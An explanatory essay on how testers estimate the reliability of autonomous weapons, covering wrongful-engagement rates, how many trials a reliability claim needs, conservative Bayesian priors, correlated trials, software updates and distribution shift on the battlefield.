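# Estimating the Reliability of Autonomous Weapons in Battlefield Conditions

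## What reliability means for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, uses nearly the same words. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that armed forces have had weapons that fit this definition for decades, including missiles that home in on radar transmitters. Software that learned from example images to tell a tank from a lorry is newer, as are the longer, less constrained missions it might allow.

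Before an armed force fields an autonomous weapon, someone has to estimate how often it will fail. Testers base this estimate on range trials, recorded data and simulated battles. All of these differ from the war in which soldiers will use the weapon, and people disagree about how much the difference matters.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists thirteen difficulties that autonomy creates for testing, from vague requirements to opaque software, and pairs each with methods that might help. It is nonbinding guidance, written mainly for government test teams.

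### A probability with blanks to fill in

Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, from t1 to t2, under given conditions. This is the standard definition, listed under *reliability (measure)* in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, with the symbol R(t1, t2).

The notation doesn't make it obvious, but someone has to define what counts as performing as required, the length and unit of the interval, and the conditions before the number means anything. In Electropedia's companion entry, *reliability*, the commission allows intervals in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and asks engineers always to state the unit. The conditions include mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. The item is also usually assumed to work at the start of the interval,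 so a breakdown on the way to the front may not count as a failure.

A brochure figure of "98% reliable" might mean that 98 machines in 100 finish a day's drive without a breakdown, or that the targeting software gave the right answer for 98 photographs in 100. Nobody can work out one of these rates from the other.

In *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen apply the same definition to unmanned machines that inspect offshore installations. They argue that measuring how well the learning software in such machines performs inevitably means measuring the reliability of the system. The "given conditions" then have to include anything that can appear in front of a camera, as well as heat, dust and vibration.

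### Two failure rates

A commander gives a hypothetical ground robot six hours to search an area of a few square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The robot drives through the area, searching with its cameras, and attacks the ones it finds. Like any vehicle, it can throw a track or drain its battery, but two other failures matter more here. A missed target is one the weapon was meant to engage but did not. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object the weapon should not attack.

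Suppose the robot attacks 90% of the armoured vehicles it comes across and 1% of the other vehicles. These numbers and the two places in the table are invented.

| | Open ground | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles encountered | 50 | 5 |
| Other vehicles encountered | 50 | 500 |
| Armoured vehicles attacked, on average | 45 | 4.5 |
| Other vehicles attacked, on average | 0.5 | 5 |
| Wrongful share of all attacks | about 1% | about 53% |

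The columns describe the same robot and differ only in the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. In the town, more than half of the robot's attacks are against vehicles it should have left alone.

The unit matters just as much, because a robot's reliability per mission can be far lower than its reliability per vehicle. If a robot is right about 99% of non-target vehicles and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting past 500 of them without a wrongful engagement is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. On open ground, where it meets only 50, the chance is about 60%.

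Combining the two failure rates into a single accuracy figure is even more misleading. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is 98.9% for the robot in the town, but a robot that never fires would score 99.0% there. Designers can also lower one failure rate by letting the other rise. Requiring the software to be more certain before it fires reduces wrongful engagements but increases missed targets, so readers learn little from either rate alone.

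Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) noted in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that machine learning had had its most striking successes where errors had minor consequences, whereas the consequences are serious when a military system designates the wrong target. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

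### When nobody is at the controls

Tank crews miss targets and sometimes fire on the wrong vehicle, but testers of a tank gun do not record those errors as faults of the gun. They measure whether the gun shoots straight, and the army trains and examines the gunner separately. An autonomous weapon has no gunner, so the judgement a gunner would exercise becomes part of the item under test.

The Department of Defense similarly says that the human operator of a traditional system observes the conditions and adjusts the system to suit them, while an autonomous system has to make those adjustments itself. Testers therefore have to find out whether it does, across conditions that may combine in billions of ways. For example, a gunner with low sun in the sight waits, moves or asks someone else to look, and no specification for the gun mentions this. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to think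 of low sun, design for it and test it.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) reach the same conclusion about safety in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a second paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They argue that testing will now have to provide explicit assurance against failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. Haugh and colleagues observe that testers themselves have relied on that common sense, on the test range as well as in the field.

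Operators also use weapons for tasks they were not designed for. Engineers built the GBU-12, an American laser-guided bomb, to destroy static targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed techniques for doing so with the same bomb. A reliability figure for the bomb against buildings did not cover this use, which depended on the crews' techniques. The Department of Defense cites the case as a warning that commanders will also want to use autonomous weapons beyond their design, and that testers will probably have to show that the weapons can do it.

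Autonomous weapons also change how failures are distributed across a force. Human gunners make somewhat different mistakes from one another, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. If one robot misidentifies a certain kind of farm trailer, every copy of it will too. Per-mission reliability calculations assume that failures are independent. When they are not, an average failure rate can describe a force that does well on most days and very badly on a few.

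Human operators are an imperfect standard for reliability. By the Department of Defense's own account, accidents with its systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators. Many automated systems also pose no new problem for testers. Anti-lock brakes, an example from Sparrow and colleagues, respond to a simple threshold on one well-understood sensor. Testing gets harder as a machine has to take more things into account.

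### Software that learned from examples

The Department of Defense uses a hypothetical delivery vehicle to show how the parts of such a machine work together. One component interprets the camera images and may rely on machine learning. Another plans the route, perhaps using rules that programmers wrote. A third combines their outputs and controls the brakes and steering. The search robot has the same structure, but it also decides whether to fire.

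A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers collect many images, label each one "armoured vehicle" or "something else", and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. The result is a long list of numbers with no explanation of why the program gives any particular answer, and Haugh and colleagues compare the output to a hunch.

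A recognition system can rely on the wrong feature. In the Department of Defense's example, a vision component might appear to recognise stop signs but actually respond to a certain shade of red. Similarly, the robot might have learned to detect churned mud because the tanks in its training images stood in it. It would then do well in every test that used similar images.

A ballistics engineer who has fired a gun at two elevations can calculate what happens in between, because physics connects the two results. A learned component in an autonomous weapon may have no equivalent model for predicting its performance between tested conditions. Good results at noon and at dusk do not guarantee a good result at four o'clock, so the tester has to run a test at that hour too.

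### Verification, validation and the two stages of testing

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the user's actual need, in the most realistic setting that testers can achieve. Suppose the specification requires a robot to recognise a stationary tank at 800 metres in daylight, nineteen times in twenty. A team can verify that on a range in a week or two. Validation is needed to assess whether the robot finds vehicles that a real enemy has parked in a wood and leaves the ambulance beside them alone.

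Specifications for autonomous systems are so hard to write that a robot can satisfy every line of one and still do something no commander wanted. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that is required both to grasp a tool and not to contact objects. Similarly, a requirement that a weapon "shall engage armoured vehicles" leaves unclear whether it should engage a burnt-out vehicle, or one whose crew is climbing out with their hands up.

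Road accidents raised the same difficulty early on. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian despite having a safety driver aboard. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before investigators had finished, asked whether that crash and others like it came from failed hardware, faulty software or deliberate design choices. If a vehicle worked as its designers intended, it would have passed verification.

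Armed forces also divide testing by stage. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and includes component tests, simulations and engineering tests of the whole system. In operational testing, typical users operate the complete system under realistic conditions. According to the National Academies' *Operational Testing and System Acquisition*, this may be the only time they do so before the system enters service. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook deals mostly with the developmental stage. The rules for the operational stage are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems separately from other systems.

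Developmental and operational tests often produce different reliability results, and did so long before weapons became autonomous. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes this gap, notes that some problems first appear in operational testing, and recommends developmental tests whose stresses are more typical of real use. There is a further gap between operational testing and war, which nobody can measure in advance.

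### Training data and test data

Training data are the examples that a learned component gets its behaviour from. Test data are separate examples or trials used to measure how well the finished system performs. Engineers keep the two apart because a component can match its training examples so closely that it fails on anything new, and testing it on those same examples would not reveal the problem.

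Too little training data makes the robot worse, while too little test data makes us less sure how good it is, without changing the robot. If a robot with little training data is mediocre, its owners will know that after thorough testing. But if they have hardly tested a robot, they have no good grounds for calling it excellent, even if rich training data have made it so.

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse how a weapon was trained with how reliable it is. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that this is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at cinema or computer frame rates, and ask whether less than ten hours can be enough for a reliable weapon. The concern is fair, but if the frames were carefully chosen stills, as they concede is likely, they could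 show far more variety than ten hours of film. Still, the size of the training set is at most a hint about how often the missile will pick the wrong vehicle, which trials would show. The same objection applies to anyone who cites the 800,000 frames as a reason for confidence.

Training and test data can share the same gaps, because engineers frequently split a single collection of images into the two sets. If the collection contains no vehicles in snow, the robot doesn't learn to recognise them in snow, and the test doesn't reveal the problem. Spahić and colleagues, summarising earlier work on how machine learning goes wrong, list an unbalanced data set and an unrepresentative evaluation set as separate sources of harm, but a split collection can have both.

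### What "only an estimate" might mean

Someone who says that nobody really knows how reliable an autonomous weapon is could be making any of three claims.

Every reliability figure is an estimate, including those for lorry engines and light bulbs, so this gives no reason to treat weapons differently.

A stronger claim is that testers have run too few trials to estimate the failure rate precisely. More trials reduce this sampling error, though rare failures can require a very large number of them. Testers can express the error as a confidence bound, which is a limit on the failure rate calculated from the results by a method that is wrong no more than a stated share of the time.

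Representativeness error arises because test conditions differ from conditions of use. If a robot has completed a thousand trials in dry scrubland, in good weather, against the same dozen target vehicles, another thousand would tighten the bound on its failure rate in those conditions but add almost nothing to what is known about its failure rate in a wet town in November. The bound doesn't account for this difference, because the calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which soldiers will use the robot. The Department of Defense similarly distinguishes the number of test points from the realism of each, and notes that repeating identical conditions does not adequately characterise a system.

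Sparrow and colleagues doubt that statistical testing can deal with that error. They argue that sampling the possible situations will not work because nobody is likely to know how often each one occurs, even without an enemy. The Department of Defense is somewhat more hopeful. It holds that testers can measure statistically how representative a component's training data were, though only by extensive testing. But a test reveals a gap in the training data only if it includes situations that the data missed, so it still matters which situations the test represents.

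Sparrow and his co-authors leave open the possibility that autonomous weapons could earn confidence. They note that armed forces accept systems containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million. Trials alone could not establish odds that low, so the analysis draws on every kind of evidence available, including a good understanding of how explosives behave. A comparable understanding is still missing for a component that may be responding to mud rather than to its intended target.

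## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose testers want to know how often the search robot attacks vehicles it should leave alone. They show it such vehicles one at a time, and each encounter is a trial that the robot passes if it doesn't attack. Its reliability, R, is the probability that it passes one trial.

If the trials are independent, a robot with reliability R passes n in a row with probability R^n. A robot with 99% reliability passes 10 trials in a row about 90% of the time, 100 about 37% of the time, and 299 slightly less than 5% of the time. A less reliable robot passes all 299 even more rarely. If testers approve only robots that pass all 299, a robot with a reliability of 99% or less has at most a 5% chance of being approved, which is what 95% confidence means.

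For any other reliability R and confidence C, the testers need enough trials to bring R^n down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides of R^n = 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which they round up to a whole number. The table shows the result at 95% confidence, along with the number of trials they need if the robot fails once.

| Claimed reliability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
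|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The number of trials in the middle column is close to three divided by the failure rate, so each extra nine in the claimed reliability requires ten times as many trials. A team that runs 20 live trials a day would need 15 days for the first row, 150 days for the second and just over four years for the third.

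Testers can't reduce the amount of testing by counting missions instead of encounters. Suppose the robot meets 500 vehicles it should leave alone on each mission in the town, and testers want to show that it has a 95% chance of finishing a mission without a wrongful engagement. The formula gives only 59 missions, but those missions contain 29,500 encounters.

The number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study of self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. Claiming 99% reliability takes 69 trials without a failure at that level, and 459 at 99% confidence.

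### What one failure costs

If the robot fails once during testing, the number of trials needed to support the 99% claim rises from 299 to 473, because the testers now have to rule out the possibility that it fails 1% of the time and failed only once by chance. A second failure raises the number to 628.

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they plan on 299 trials, see one failure and then decide to carry on to 473, a robot with a reliability of 99% has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing is then about 7.6%, so the confidence drops from 95% to about 92.4%.

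A strict test also rejects many robots that meet the claim. A robot that fails once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a 99% claim allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials is rejected about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build a robot far more reliable than the claim requires, or pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

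### Reliability too high to test

The same arithmetic applies in civil aviation, but at much lower failure rates. Regulators wanted critical systems on airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could show that software met the requirement.

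In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they tested a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

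Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as engineers remove faults. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found early signs of the same problem in test data from a command and control system. Its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rare and take longer to find.

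The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several programs for the same task and let the programs vote. If two programs each make an error once in 1,000 inputs, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same input only once in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent errors would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, even for programs written separately. An ambulance half hidden by a hedge is likely to be hard for any recognition program, so requiring two of them to agree before the robot fires helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests.

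Neither paper rules out testing for more modest claims. Butler and Finelli address failure rates below one in ten million per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini thought accurate predictions were often possible at lower levels of reliability. They also noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers give up some safety for protection from the enemy. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

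Whether a modest claim is good enough depends on how much the weapon is used. A wrongful engagement rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials to show, which a determined army could manage. But if 200 robots each meet 500 civilian vehicles a day, that rate means about 100 wrongful engagements a day. An average of one a day would require a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean trials to show.

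### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to driving. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries would need only a few million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it was below a limit, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving alone before selling them.

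Ten years later, Waymo has driven about that far, with more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million of its miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). At that pace it covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

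So the distance was less of an obstacle than it looked in 2016. But Waymo covered it by putting cars into service and improved the software along the way, while the formula's 275 million miles apply to a car that stays the same and causes no deaths. Problems can also appear after a long record. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones.

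No weapon can build up a record like this in peacetime, because it does its actual job only in war. A robotaxi does its job every day, on the streets where it will work tomorrow. An army could drive the search robot, disarmed, through its own towns and log every vehicle it would have attacked. That might produce thousands of cheap, useful trials against civilian traffic, but none would include enemy vehicles or burning streets. Even this is difficult for a missile, since each full flight uses one up.

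### Starting from a belief

Testers who can't run 2,995 trials may still know something about the robot before the first one, but the classical formula doesn't take this knowledge into account. It also doesn't give the probability that the robot is good enough, which is the number most people want. Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a robot that isn't good enough would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time.

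Bayesian inference estimates how likely each possible failure rate is, given the test results. Before testing, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them after testing. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so they tend to pick a convenient probability distribution. When the robot fails rarely or never in testing, the answer depends heavily on that choice, because the data do little to correct a bad one.

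Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) get round this problem with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Earlier versions of the method dealt with conventional safety-critical systems, such as nuclear protection systems, that had passed every test. Zhao and colleagues extended it to allow for occasional failures and applied it to self-driving cars, but it works for anything that passes or fails repeated trials.

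The assessor begins with a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors fit this belief, because it does not specify how the 90% is spread over rates up to 1 in 10,000 or how the other 10% is spread over higher rates.

The method then uses the prior that leaves the assessor least confident after testing. Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the robot passes every trial. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a robot with that rate is less likely to pass every trial than a better one, so a clean record is weaker evidence for it. The prior puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because a robot that barely exceeds the claimed rate is more likely to pass every trial than one that fails more often.

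With only two possible failure rates left, Bayes' rule is short. Write ε for the rate in the prior belief (1 in 10,000), θ for the confidence in it (90%) and p for the rate in the claim (1 in 1,000). After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose that of 1,000 robot designs, 900 are good and fail an average of once in 10,000 trials, while 100 are bad and fail once in 1,000. If each design goes through 830 trials, about 828 good designs and 44 bad ones will have no failures. Of these 872 designs, 95% are good. So 830 trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, whereas the classical formula requires 2,995.

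If the assessor is only 50% confident beforehand, there are 500 designs of each kind, and it takes about 3,270 trials to reduce the bad ones to 5% of the survivors, which is more than the classical count. The break-even point is a prior confidence of about 56%. Below that, an assessor who uses this method has to test for longer than one who ignores prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, it took 69 million miles without a death to show that the car was at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% prior confidence, it took 476 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

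The method cannot support a claim stricter than the assessor's prior belief. If that belief is about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, no number of failure-free trials can establish a rate of 1 in 20,000, because the belief allows for the possibility that every good robot has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the number of trials required. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence also accepts that no robot has a failure rate below one in a million. If the robot fails once, the number of trials required rises from 830 to about 7,660. Under the worst prior, good designs now fail only once in a million trials, so a failure is strong evidence of a bad design. The classical method requires about 4,740 trials when there is one failure.

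### What could justify the belief

The reduction from 2,995 trials to 830 comes entirely from the prior. If the prior should have been 50% rather than 90%, 830 trials without a failure justify only 68% confidence in the claim. A manufacturer with a deadline has a reason to prefer the higher prior.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing the prior from simulations, checks on simple safety subsystems and the history of similar products. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss similar kinds of evidence in safety-argument templates they wrote for the UK's defence laboratory. They base confidence in a learned sensor on real and simulated trials and on the quality of the development process, and they treat a separate safety monitor as a further part of the argument. They also ask assessors to write down "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might not hold, such as thin test coverage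 or personal bias.

History is the hardest of these sources to use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, an army would need eight earlier weapons from the same method, all with failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate for each weapon would have taken about 30,000 trials without a failure, or the equivalent in service. The eight would also have to resemble the new weapon in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of similarity for software.

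Simple safety subsystems look more promising. A car can have a separate device, with no learned components, that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can check that device by conventional methods. The search robot could have a similar device that blocks firing, for example outside a boundary on the map. This could justify a strong belief that the robot will not attack anything beyond the boundary. Inside the boundary, the learned component still has to tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and a 90% prior for that task would be hard to defend today.

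Simulated trials can also support a prior, to the extent that the simulation can be trusted. The assessor must not count any evidence twice, so live trials that helped to form the prior cannot also be among the 830.

### Trials that are not independent

These counts assume that the trials are independent, that the system does not change during testing, and that testers draw the trials from the situations soldiers will face.

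Trials on a test range can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a team runs 300 trials in 30 sessions of ten, and in each session the robot passes the same parked lorry ten times in the same light. If the robot gets the first pass right, it will probably get the other nine right. If all ten results in a session always agree, the team has run only 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure support a reliability of about 90%, but the team may believe it has shown 99%. Moving the lorry, changing the light and swapping in other vehicles between trials reduces the problem, but makes each trial slower and more expensive.

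Failures also cluster in use, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. A system's inputs usually change gradually, so a system that enters a situation it handles badly tends to stay there for a while. A first error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors, and conditions can become steadily more stressful during a mission. The robot might go weeks without a wrongful engagement, then make ten in a row in a street full of smoke.

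Salako and Zhao model the trials with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. If these are equal, the trials are independent, and if the second is larger, failures come in bursts. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to the case of an assessor who thinks the trials are probably independent but isn't certain.

In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. As trials without a failure accumulate, confidence in the claim rises for a while and then, surprisingly, falls. A very long run without failures fits a good system, but it fits other explanations even better, such as trials that were too easy or scoring that missed some failures. If the assessor gave those explanations any weight at the start, they eventually become more probable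 than a good system.

A few isolated failures can remove this ceiling on confidence. They show that the trials can expose failures and that failures don't always come in bursts, so later successes are stronger evidence of reliability. The test must then be longer, as in the simpler calculations. Confidence also avoids the eventual decline if the system might be perfect, though it may level off too low. Salako and Zhao have in mind nuclear reactor protection software that is simple enough to contain no faults. It isn't realistic to expect that of a component that learned to recognise vehicles from examples.

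These calculations are deliberately pessimistic, and they don't mean that testers should stop collecting evidence at some point. But an assessor who suspects that the trials are too easy needs harder and more varied ones.

### Software that changes

Developers update software constantly, and they are most likely to do so just after a failure. Strictly, each update returns the classical count to zero, because the system that passed the earlier trials no longer exists. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on cars, notes that the redesign after a fatal failure could also make the data on that failure obsolete.

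A fix usually makes the robot better, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. This is a serious concern with learned components, because retraining the robot on pictures of farm trailers, for example, changes many of the numbers that also determine how it responds to ambulances.

Zhao and colleagues also adapt conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much of the evidence from an old version still counts after an update. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their car example, the old version has already covered 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs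 about 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

The same calculation applies to the robot that passed 830 trials. If the assessor is 99% confident that an update did no harm, the new version needs about 240 more clean trials. At 80% confidence, it needs about 2,190. That is more than the 830 trials needed by an assessor who ignores the old trials but starts out 90% confident that the new version meets the 1 in 10,000 goal. The second assessor would need separate grounds for that confidence, because believing that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor is a weaker starting point.

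Repeated fixing and retesting can also lead to overstated confidence. Suppose developers restart the 299-trial test with a new version after every failure, and field the first version that passes. If ten successive versions are each 99% reliable, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An assessor who sees only the successful test would report 95% confidence. To interpret that result, the assessor also needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

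Even a complete history of one unchanged robot, tested in independent trials, supports a claim only about situations like those in the trials.

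## What battlefield data can and cannot represent

A robot that passes thousands of trials in clear weather may still fail often in smoke. To get from test results to a failure rate in war, testers need to know how often the robot fails in each kind of situation and how often it will meet each kind. Together these give a weighted average:

failure rate in use = sum over situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation).

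The shares make up the operational profile, and they add up to 100%.

Suppose the search robot misclassifies 0.1% of vehicles in clear conditions and 5% in smoke and clutter. If testers run 95% of their trials in clear conditions, they measure a misclassification rate of about 0.35%. In a war where 40% of its encounters take place in smoke and clutter, the same robot would misclassify about 2.1% of vehicles, roughly six times the rate measured in testing.

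More trials on the 95/5 mix would not have revealed the problem, because they do not reduce representativeness error. The error here comes from distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs a system was trained or tested on and the mix it encounters in use. When only the shares change, testers who recorded the conditions of each trial can correct for the shift by multiplying the failure rate in each condition by its new share. But the corrected estimate is imprecise, because only 150 of the 3,000 trials on the original mix took place in smoke. If the robot failed 8 of those 150, its failure rate in smoke could plausibly be anything from 2% to 10%, and its overall rate in the war anything from about 1% to 4%.

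Reweighting no longer works when the situations themselves change. Testers may have measured the 5% in white smoke from grenades, while the smoke in the war is black and comes from burning fuel. The change can also be slow. A National Academies committee on testing AI for the US Air Force warns that dirt on a sensor or gradual changes in a landscape can degrade performance too slowly for anyone to notice at any one moment.

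### Situations that nobody tested

Some situations never come up in testing, so testers have no failure rate to put into the sum. Call their share of use w. For all the trials show, the robot might fail every time in these situations, so the most that testers can guarantee is

p(use) ≤ (1 − w) × p(tested) + w,

where p(tested) is the failure rate across the situations they did test. If w is 2%, testers cannot guarantee a reliability above 98%, even after a million trials without a failure. To support a claim of 99.9%, they would have to cover the situations that make up at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters.

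The robot probably wouldn't fail every time in the untested situations. If an assessor can show that it fails at most one time in ten there, the last term shrinks from 2% to 0.2%. But the assessor has to base this on something other than the trials, such as an understanding of what the learned component responds to.

The Department of Defense's guidebook lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle, and eight kinds of terrain factor, from vegetation to snow. It also includes bystanders, wildlife, friendly forces and enemy actions, and puts the total at billions to trillions of possible combinations of conditions. If each weather and terrain factor has just three levels, such as low, medium and high, those factors alone produce 3^18 combinations, or about 387 million.

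A reliability claim needs the same number of trials however many combinations exist, just as pollsters can learn about a country of millions by questioning a thousand people. If testers could draw 2,995 trials at random from the encounters the robot will have, and it passed them all, they could claim 99.9% reliability even with almost every combination untested. But testers cannot sample at random from a war that hasn't happened. They use the conditions they can think of, reach and afford, and w is the share of the war that falls outside those conditions.

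Logs of earlier operations can help estimate w. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet in the log is roughly the share of logged encounters that are the only one of their kind. If an army has logged 1,000 encounters and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, about 2% of further encounters will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the army sorts encounters into kinds, and it holds only if the next operation resembles the logged ones.

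### When targets are rare

The mix of objects matters as much as the mix of conditions, which is why more than half of the search robot's attacks in the town were wrongful. Even a better recogniser has this problem. Suppose it detects 99% of targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of other objects. If 1 object in 10 is a target, 1,000 objects produce 99 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so 92% of alarms are correct. If 1 object in 200 is a target, they produce about 5 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so only 33% are correct.

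Test collections often hide this effect. In a collection where half the images show targets, 99% of the same recogniser's alarms would be right. A developer who honestly quoted that figure could badly mislead a commander in a town full of civilian traffic.

When 1 object in 200 is a target, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200 to bring the share of alarms that are correct back up to 92%. Testers would need about 6,600 trials on non-targets, without any false alarms, to show that the rate had fallen that far. An army preparing for a place where targets are this rare therefore needs many pictures of tractors, buses and ambulances. These are easier to get than pictures of enemy tanks, but military collections are less likely to include them.

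### Why war supplies poor data

A learned recogniser needs many examples of each kind of target and of anything it might mistake for one. The examples should be labelled correctly, come from the same kind of sensor as the weapon's, and cover the distances, angles, lighting and states of damage that the weapon will encounter.

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that after training, an autonomous system must still collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it if it is to perform as intended. Conflict makes this difficult because it is harsh, changeable and complex, and includes an enemy who wants the system to fail. For the search robot, mud on a lens makes the data incomplete, a knocked camera makes them inaccurate, and a new type of vehicle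 makes them differ from the training set.

Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems are certain to fail in ways that nobody can anticipate, and he calls these failures "known unknowns". In a UNIDIR press release (2021), he describes their failure modes as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and considers the systems unique among weapons in this respect.

This does not by itself rule out a reliable estimate. A car insurer cannot foresee which drivers will crash, but it can predict fairly well how many will, because next year's drivers and roads will be much like last year's. Holland Michel's argument is strongest against this assumption of similarity. If the robot's surroundings differ from those in its tests, even a well-measured average may not apply in war.

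The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future war are unavailable, and that adversaries hide their plans and mislead observers. Pictures of their equipment are easier to get, for instance from parades and exports, but parade pictures show tanks that are clean, intact and in full view, which tanks in battle often aren't.

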